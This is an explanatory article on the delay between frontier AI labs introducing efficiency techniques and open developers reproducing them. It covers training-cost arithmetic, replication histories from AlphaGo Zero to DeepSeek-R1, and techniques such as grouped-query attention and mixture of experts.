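# How long open-source developers take to reproduce frontier AI labs' efficiency techniques, and what the delay depends on

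## What does it mean to catch up with a frontier lab's efficiency techniques?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The most capable ones come from a few heavily funded companies called frontier labs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five of them, including OpenAI. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computation, so the labs keep looking for efficiency techniques, which are methods that reach the same result with less computation, memory, data or money.

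Other developers, from universities and volunteer groups to companies that give their models away, learn these techniques later through papers, shared code and people who change jobs. How much later depends on what counts as catching up. It could mean knowing how a technique works, having a model as good as the lab's, or being able to pay for the training. A developer can match the lab's model without ever learning how the lab built it. People often conflate the three, and then a claim that open developers are some number of months behind has no clear meaning.

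### What it costs to train and run a model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine what it predicts. Training is the search for good values for them. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which labs began to scale up in 2024. In this stage, the model works through problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. Running the trained model to answer users is called inference.

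Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into a model, and the unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A simple approximation covers pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more operations. Inference needs only the first 2. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own count was 3.14 × 10²³. Some newer models, called "mixture of experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one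 token, so for them N is the number of parameters used per token.

Converting FLOP into dollars requires the chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice (the utilisation), and the hourly rent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide the FLOP by the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the rent. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, GPT-3's training computation would cost between $400,000 and $1.8 million. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier estimated that the original run cost about $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. The FLOP count is the same in both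 cases, so better learning methods don't explain the drop. Faster and cheaper chips can make an old model affordable to developers who don't know a lab's secrets.

The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Labs first run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million including all the trial and error, four times the cost of the final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%.

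In principle this favours followers, because a developer who knows which experiments worked can skip the rest. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% (a lower bound) without its video models in the training total. Denain and Wu say the question can't be settled with estimates from only three companies and such wide error bars.

The same gap between a run and a research programme explains much of the confusion about DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The cost of about $6 million that made its V3 model of December 2024 famous covers one training run. Amodei, a competitor, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips, worth on the order of $1 billion.

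Inference costs little per word but becomes expensive with millions of users. According to Rethink Priorities, renting the hardware to run BLOOM, a public model about the size of GPT-3, cost about $240 a day in 2022 and yielded 150 million English words. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, including research, and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 alone was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serve customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

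### What a technique saves

The usual measure of a training technique is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. With a 2x multiplier, a developer can train a $10 million model for $5 million, or still spend $10 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $20 million. Amodei writes that labs nearly always choose the better model, because a more capable system is worth so much to them. Efficiency techniques therefore lower the cost of reaching any level of ability that the frontier has already passed, but not the cost of reaching the frontier itself.

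Amodei describes most efficiency gains as small, around 1.2x, with an occasional 2x and, rarely, a 10x. Independent gains multiply, so four techniques worth 1.2x each give 1.2⁴, or about 2.07x. A follower who has missed all four needs about twice the compute for the same model, even though none of the four is important on its own.

A multiplier can also change with the amount of compute. In experiments discussed in Epoch AI's newsletter, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3x advantage over the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26x advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer who can run only small tests may see a small gain and pass over a technique that would help much more at a lab's scale.

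Efficiency techniques fall into four kinds, though many real ones straddle two.

Some techniques change the learning method (the model's design or the recipe for training it). In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used a model named Chinchilla to show that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They should have lowered N and raised D in the formula. Rethink Priorities estimates that this correction cuts the compute needed to train a GPT-3 equivalent roughly threefold.

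Other techniques get more work out of the same hardware. A chip can calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which are more precise but slower to process. Switching raises the chip's maximum speed by about half, according to the figures Denain and Wu use. This reduces the chip hours and the rent, but not the FLOP count. Amodei still counts such gains as compute multipliers, so anyone comparing two multipliers needs to check whether each refers to a saving in arithmetic or in money.

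Better data is the third kind. Developers filter out junk, write artificial examples, or use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example of distillation was DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before it could be copied.

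The last kind of technique makes it cheaper to serve users. Each new token a model writes depends on all the earlier ones, so the model stores intermediate results for those tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. With long texts and many users, the cache fills the chips' memory. DeepSeek found a way to compress it, one of the innovations that Amodei singles out in V3. Savings on inference now help with training too, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing attempted answers. They also contribute to falling prices, along with better chips and competition. The price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold over 45 months, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

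### What "open" means, and what counts as a replication

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with its training code and data recipe, so an outsider could in principle train it again. Most models described as "open-source" in the news are only open-weight. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Some models are fully open. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

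The difference matters a lot for efficiency techniques. With downloaded weights, anyone can see the model's size and design, run it, and work on running it more cheaply, but they can learn little about how it was trained. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's V3 (N in the formula) but not the number of tokens it was trained on (D). They therefore have to take both D and the training compute on trust.

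Replication, in the strict sense, means training a new model from scratch that matches a published one in design and performance. Cottier's test requires an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The exact threshold is a judgement call, but some threshold is necessary because many models resemble GPT-3 without being copies of it. Meta's OPT-175B, released two years after GPT-3, passed as a replication. BLOOM and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, released the same year as OPT-175B, were similar to GPT-3 but had their own designs. They don't count as replications, but they are evidence that their developers could probably have replicated GPT-3.

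Replication is one of four routes by which Cottier, in the Rethink Priorities case studies, traces diffusion, the spread of models, code, data and know-how between developers:

- Open publication: the original developer makes the thing public, or allows someone else to.
- Replication: another developer trains an equivalent model from scratch, to the standard just described.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something as good or better.
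- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same idea independently.

Cottier left out leaks by staff and espionage, which in 2022 didn't seem to have played a part.

### Four lags

"How long does it take?" has at least four answers, depending on where the clock starts and stops.

| Lag | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure lag | a frontier lab first uses a technique internally | outsiders can read how it works |
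| Code lag | outsiders can read how it works | anyone can download working code |
| Performance lag | working code is public | an open-weight model performs as well as the lab's did |
| Affordability lag | that open-weight model exists | one person can pay to train its equal |

The performance lag is measured against the model the lab had when it introduced the technique. Comparing open models with the lab's newest one measures something different, because the lab keeps improving its models. The affordability lag concerns training. Running a model becomes feasible much sooner. Cottier estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and money to run a GPT-3-like model on their own, when only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one.

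The lags don't have to come in order. When a company publishes its paper, code and weights on the same day, there is no code lag. Open developers also sometimes match a lab's performance while its method is still secret. By Amodei's account, DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, got results similar to OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI released o1's preview. OpenAI had not published o1's training recipe, so the disclosure lag for the technique had not ended.

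That lag is the one outsiders can seldom observe, because it begins on the day a lab adopts a new method. Labs have good reasons to keep that date quiet, and they don't announce it. Outsiders can't easily infer it from a jump in efficiency either, because companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, as Denain and Wu note, and outsiders often don't know how much went into a particular model. Amodei says that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, but he names none of Anthropic's and gives the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as a few tens of millions of dollars.

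The few dates that exist come from papers the labs held back. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on Gopher, a stronger model, by about nine, in both cases partly to put off wide access to a powerful system. Those delays are measured from when each paper could have been ready, so the full disclosure lag was longer. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but didn't describe it publicly until December 2021. Both cases also concern whole models that the labs did eventually write up. A technique that a lab never publishes has no end date and can't be included in an average, so any average over the known cases is too short.

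The start date is even harder to determine when several labs discover the same technique independently. When DeepSeek published its efficiency methods, Amodei expected American labs to adopt them soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". If one of those labs had already been using the same methods for a year, DeepSeek would still appear first in the public record, which would show no lag.

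## How long did earlier replications take?

Labs rarely reveal when they adopted a technique, but they and the people who copy them do announce finished systems. Six systems from 2017 to 2024 have both a dated public result and at least one public successor: AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, GPT-4 and o1. The lags below run from the lab's first public result, so they exclude any time the lab had the system before then. Few of the successors are strict replications. Some developers followed a published design, others worked from hints, and others only reached the same scores.

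### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses this output to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network alone. The program plays many games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winners, and the improved network plays the next round. DeepMind explained the method but did not release the trained network.

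Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, soon started a public version called Leela Zero. Its developers describe it as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of the published system, but it came without a trained network. They estimate that recomputing DeepMind's would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. But self-play games don't depend on one another, so many computers can share the work. At that rate, 1,700 home computers running without a break would finish in a year. Volunteers with a graphics card ran a program that downloaded the current network, played games against itself and sent them to a central server, where the project trained the next network.

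Leela Zero beat many professionals, including Chinese national champions, but also made some very amateurish mistakes, according to SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*. Nobody can say exactly when it caught up with AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero for a match.

Facebook, now called Meta, replicated the technique faster by paying for the computation. In May 2018, about six and a half months after DeepMind's paper, it released ELF OpenGo, the first well-funded copy, along with its trained network. Training took about two weeks on some 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and the program won all 20 of its games against top professionals. In February 2019, 16 months after DeepMind's paper, David Wu, who worked outside both companies, published KataGo. It overtook ELF OpenGo's final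 network after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo used at most 570 GPU-days, compared with roughly 28,000 for ELF OpenGo, and this reduction of about 50 times came mostly from better methods.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It held back the full model as too dangerous to release and published smaller versions in stages.

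Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size by June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimated that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in cloud fees. The training itself cost Leahy nothing because Google lent a cluster of its own AI chips (TPUs) that was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. Leahy had to guess details missing from OpenAI's paper, including how the learning rate changed during training, and used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) because the usual one needed too much memory.

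Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their replication of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they rebuilt it from the published description, collecting the pages behind Reddit links with more than three upvotes. They then removed duplicates, non-English text and very short documents. They couldn't check whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't answer their questions. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Google again donated the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000. The same training has since become far cheaper.

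Gokaslan and colleagues stress that neither student had worked on language models before. That makes the replication sound easier than it was for the field as a whole, because the students had a lot to build on. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and kept nearly all its settings. OpenAI had also published the tool that cuts text into tokens and, by then, a version of GPT-2 half the size of the full one. It released the full model in November, so the students were less than three months ahead. Their dataset stayed in use longer than their model. People downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

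### GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020, sold access through an online service and kept the weights private. The first explicit replication that Rethink Priorities counted as a success, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, 23 months later. Cottier's estimates for the two models, with 90% ranges for the costs, are these:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
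|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The totals in the second row aren't independent evidence that replication was cheaper. Cottier had no record of either company's experiments and multiplied the final-run costs by roughly two to five, based on intuition and one expert's opinion. The eightfold gap between the totals therefore mostly reflects the sevenfold gap between the final runs.

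That sevenfold gap has better support. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which has 2.5 times the top speed and rented for a similar price in 2022. The A100 also has more than twice the memory, so a model of this size fits on fewer chips. Rethink Priorities estimates that the newer chip can be up to six times as efficient, which would account for most of the difference. The method changed little. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT*, the Meta team's own account, that they largely followed GPT-3's published design and settings.

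The training run was difficult even though Meta already had the design. Meta used 992 A100s, each sustaining up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that speed, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take 25 days without interruption, but Meta's run took about two months. Hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. They took more than 100 machines out of service. The model's errors also sometimes shot up, and the team then went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall and switched back.

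#### How good was the copy?

On 16 standard language tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. Results on the others were erratic or hard to compare. Its average score was about 2% below GPT-3's, just close enough to meet Cottier's threshold for a replication.

Many people who used both GPT-3 and OPT-175B found OPT-175B much worse in practice, and some preferred a model one-ninth its size. After readers raised this, Cottier wrote that OPT-175B probably wouldn't have counted as a successful replication if the research were started again. If it doesn't count, 23 months is too short an estimate of how long replication took, and by Cottier's strict test nobody had replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022.

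The 23-month figure also relies on a model with restricted access. Meta let anyone download the smaller OPT models but gave the largest only to researchers who applied. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first model of GPT-3's size and quality that anyone could download, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper.

#### Where the 23 months went

Most of that time passed before Meta started. Its training run finished in January 2022, and producing the model took an estimated 78 days, so the work began about 17 months after OpenAI's paper. Publication followed about four months after training ended.

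DeepMind was much quicker. It finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It already had the chips and the engineers, and had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google had been held back by not realising how useful very large language models were and how predictable the benefits of scale were, which they learned from GPT-3. Google, which had paid less attention to language models, took about 18 months to pass GPT-3.

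For everyone else the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced people. Cottier thinks data and ideas mattered much less, since data was relatively cheap and most ideas were public. Money and skill can partly replace each other. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022. With about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of billion-parameter models could have done it, because they could afford failed runs and poor utilisation. Cottier calls the model used to estimate these figures too simple, but it fits the record. As far as Cottier could tell, every comparable language model in the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one.

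#### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3, which fell short, gives the clearest view of the obstacles. The group began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build a public replication of the model, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Leahy, one of the founders, had access to Google's donated TPUs from the GPT-2 project, but VentureBeat reported that the group decided even this generous supply wouldn't be enough for a model of GPT-3's size.

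In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered to provide the GPUs free of charge if EleutherAI would thank it prominently, make a smaller distilled version of the model and publish the weights. By July the group had code that could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but the GPUs hadn't arrived, which EleutherAI (2021) blamed on a global shortage. In the meantime the group trained models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters on the TPUs.

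The largest model EleutherAI eventually trained, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 and has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. It averaged 49.3% on seven language tests, against 54.0% for the largest GPT-3, according to EleutherAI (2022). On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0% and the largest GPT-3 scored 33.4%.

The evidence supports the hardware explanation. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report that they trained on 96 A100s, each running at 117 trillion operations a second. At that rate, GPT-3's training would have taken almost 11 months nonstop, compared with 25 days on Meta's cluster. Black and colleagues noticed an error in their code partway through training, but with so few chips, they were too far along to start again. Small experiments later suggested that the error had done no harm.

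Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier that the team had been limited more by computing power than by talent. Cottier took this to mean that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough chips. He was only 65% confident, because people tend to underestimate the difficulty of such a run until they have done one. Meta's two months of crashes support that caution, as do comments from Stella Biderman, another leading member of the team. She said the team had learned a lot from its smaller models and from talking to researchers at the big labs, and had "probably got a bit lucky".

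Missing information delayed EleutherAI comparatively little. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of public training code added two months to the project (range one to six), and the lack of data and data-processing code added another four weeks. Using GPT-3's published settings saved about a month. These are rough guesses, but they leave most of the 19 months between the group's founding and the release unexplained.

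EleutherAI was short of volunteers' time as well as chips. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest, delivered late or didn't deliver at all. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI called this its biggest obstacle, because most contributors couldn't keep up research on top of a 40-hour job. By then the group also had less reason to train large models, since it had wanted researchers to have a model like GPT-3 to study and other organisations were now releasing them. The lack of chips explains why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters in 2022, but it was partly by choice that the group didn't try again.

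### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, won an international competition by a wide margin in late November 2020. DeepMind described the design only in outline. On 15 July 2021, a little over seven months later, a University of Washington team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published the full AlphaFold 2 method the same day, so the team had worked without it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the team knew some broad features of the design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations.

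RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On the competition's proteins, it scored about 80 out of 100 for structural similarity, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI suggests that it may have needed only about half the training compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹. The lower figure is uncertain because it assumes that each of the 64 V100s had a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second. The V100's specialised circuits can reach 125 trillion, and if the team used the same share of that top speed, training took almost 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

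Experts with ideas of their own took seven months to build something nearly as good as AlphaFold 2 from hints, but reproducing AlphaFold 2 itself took longer. DeepMind released the model's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. Two EleutherAI members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, had begun a replication in January 2021, and EleutherAI still described it as unfinished that July. An academic and industry group later completed a replication, OpenFold, which anyone can retrain and which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group released trained weights in June 2022, 19 months after the competition and 11 months after DeepMind published its method.

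### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, design, training data or training compute. Outsiders therefore couldn't strictly replicate it, but they could try to match its results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months later in July 2024, was the first open-weight model widely seen as doing so. It matched or beat the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 on standard tests of knowledge and programming, though OpenAI had newer models by then.

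Meta matched GPT-4's results by spending heavily on compute. It trained a 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 120 times GPT-3's total. The run used about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $60 million at $2 an hour. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute somewhat lower, so Meta's training may have been less efficient than OpenAI's.

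The shortest lag was four months, for o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, with its weights, in January 2025. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, a few points below o1, and the two were about even in competition mathematics. OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained o1, and DeepSeek's description of R1 was also incomplete.

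Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o. Most of R1's compute went into V3, the general model it was built on, which DeepSeek had already trained for about $6 million. DeepSeek later said the added reasoning training cost only $294,000. The four months therefore cover one extra stage of training on top of a strong model, whereas Meta had to train OPT-175B from scratch.

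DeepSeek may not have been the fastest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and a working prototype is far from a finished product, but a lab with ample chips and an equally good base model could plausibly have moved that fast.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

| Original and first public result | Successor and release | Lag | What the successor matched | Successor's final training run |
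|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6.5 months | Superhuman play; no direct match possible | About 2,000 GPUs for two weeks |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Text prediction on most datasets | About $50,000 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Design; test scores within about 2% | $1.7 million |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | Most of the accuracy (80 against 90) | 64 GPUs for four weeks |
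| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months | Design and accuracy, with training code | No comparable figure |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Test scores | About $60 million |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Most test scores | About $6 million, nearly all for the base model |

Replication times for language models fell from 23 months for GPT-3 to 16 and then 4 months for later models, but any trend rests on these three data points and starts with the slowest case on record. The two oldest cases in the table took only about six months each.

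The delay depends more on who does the copying than on the year. DeepMind passed GPT-3 after seven months. Google came close after about 18 months and Meta after 23, but EleutherAI never did. The spread for this single target is almost as wide as the range across the whole table. Meta made three of the successors, and its two language models allow a somewhat fairer comparison between years. Its lag fell from 23 months to 16, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and kept GPT-4's secret. But Meta's final run cost about 35 times as much the second time. Meta had become far more willing to pay, so the shorter lag doesn't show that replication had become easier.

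The followers also differed in what they already had. The Brown students could adapt working code for a very similar model, and DeepSeek had a base model ready when o1 appeared. GPT-3 was so much larger than earlier models that few organisations had the chips, or the conviction, to repeat it. Lags seem to be short when the new system is a modest step beyond what followers can already build, and long when it needs far more computing than they have been prepared to buy.

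Replication has become easier in some ways. Chips are faster for the price, and developers can start from public tools and open-weight models that didn't exist in 2020. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which others put serious effort into something once one lab has shown that it works. But frontier models have kept advancing, and Llama 3.1 405B cost far more to train than the original GPT-3 despite four years of progress.

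The start dates could also hide or create a trend. If labs now hold new systems back for longer than OpenAI held back GPT-3, the public lag can shrink while the real lag stays the same. The table also includes only successes, so it omits EleutherAI's attempt.

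## How quickly do single efficiency techniques reach public code?

A finished system combines dozens of techniques, so the time it took someone to match GPT-3 or o1 is a poor guide to how fast any one technique spread. This section therefore follows techniques individually and measures two lags from each one's first publication. The first lag ends when anyone can download usable code, and the second ends when a leading open-weight model or a widely used serving system (software that runs a model for many users) adopts the technique. The adoption lag has ranged from less than a month to three and a half years. Techniques that need only new software have spread in months, while most of those that change the model's design had to wait until someone trained a new model.

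### Multi-query and grouped-query attention

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and gives more weight to the values of tokens whose keys match better. Each layer does this in many parallel "heads", which can pick up different relationships. The key-value cache stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens.

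The chip has to read the whole cache from memory for each new token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out when this becomes the bottleneck. For a text of n tokens, a model of width d and a batch of b texts, the ratio of memory reads to arithmetic operations is roughly n/d + 1/b. Chips can do about a hundred arithmetic operations in the time it takes to do one memory read, so the ratio has to be far below 1 to keep their arithmetic units busy. Larger batches shrink the 1/b term, but n/d grows with the length of the text.

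Shazeer, then an engineer at Google, proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. With h heads, this divides the n/d term by h. In a translation model with eight heads, the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Translation quality dropped from 26.7 to 26.5 on a 100-point scale, and training took about as long as before.

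Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* in May 2023. This compromise between ordinary and multi-query attention divides the heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values. In their tests on a large text model, ordinary attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6, while grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. They also showed how to convert an existing model by averaging the keys and values within each group, then training it for another 5% of the original compute.

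The amount of memory saved is simple to calculate. Each token needs one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Take a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128 that stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions. If every head has its own keys and values, a token takes 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB. With 8 shared key-value heads, which is what Llama 3 70B actually has, it takes 327,680 bytes. A long conversation multiplies the difference:

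| Key-value heads | Memory per token | Memory for 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (ordinary attention) | 2.6 MB | 84 GB |
| 8 (grouped-query) | 0.33 MB | 10.5 GB |
| 1 (multi-query) | 0.04 MB | 1.3 GB |

The model's 70 billion parameters take up another 140 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips therefore has about 500 GB left for caches. That is enough for 5 such conversations with ordinary attention, or 47 with 8 key-value heads.

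Shazeer's paper on multi-query attention included the code, and the change only deletes one letter from a few lines, but open developers mostly ignored it for three years. Google used the technique in its large model PaLM in April 2022. *SantaCoder* (2023) describes an early open example, a small programming model that came out in January 2023, 38 months after Shazeer's paper. Meta's first LLaMA, released a month later, still used ordinary attention.

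Part of the reason is probably that multi-query attention mainly saves money for developers who serve many users or handle long texts, and few open developers did either before 2023. The technique also carried some risk. When Ainslie and colleagues trained models with it from scratch, the training error often spiked, and the finished models broke down when trained further on tasks with long inputs. Developers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 also had a reason to keep its design.

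Grouped-query attention reached public code with almost no delay. Falcon 40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, already had grouped heads when it came out in the same month as the paper by Ainslie and colleagues at Google. Training a 40-billion-parameter model takes more than a few days, so Falcon's developers must have had the idea before the paper appeared. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that grouped heads shrink the cache for 2,048 tokens from 10 GB to 335 MB in the later 180-billion-parameter version. Ainslie and colleagues also credit a Google colleague, Markus Rabe, with developing the method independently and putting it in a public code library.

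Meta adopted grouped-query attention in the larger Llama 2 models in July 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team first trained 30-billion-parameter test models on 150 billion tokens each. Grouped-query attention did about as well as ordinary attention and, on average, better than multi-query attention. It also suited Meta's hardware, because the largest models ran on eight chips and each chip could hold one of the eight key-value heads. With multi-query attention, every chip would have needed a copy of the single shared head, which would have cancelled the extra memory saving.

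By 2024 DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, was ahead in reducing the memory used by the key-value (KV) cache. Its latent attention stores a compressed summary from which the model can recover the keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3's cache size at 1,152 bytes per token per layer, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 70B and 65,536 if V3 had used ordinary attention.

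### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of these are in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with several alternatives, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small network called a router scores every expert for the token and picks the few with the highest scores. A softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to compute a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. If the best two experts score 2 and 1, for example, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

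Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Based on the dimensions in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), each expert has about 176 million parameters, so eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45 billion. Each token uses a quarter of those, about 11.3 billion. Every token also uses attention and the other shared parts, which add 1.6 billion. Mixtral therefore has 47 billion parameters in total but does only as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model.

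Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most tests while using about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. It scored 70.6% on a broad knowledge exam, where Llama 2 70B scored 69.9%. But all 47 billion of Mixtral's parameters have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so the design suits a company with many users better than a hobbyist with one graphics card.

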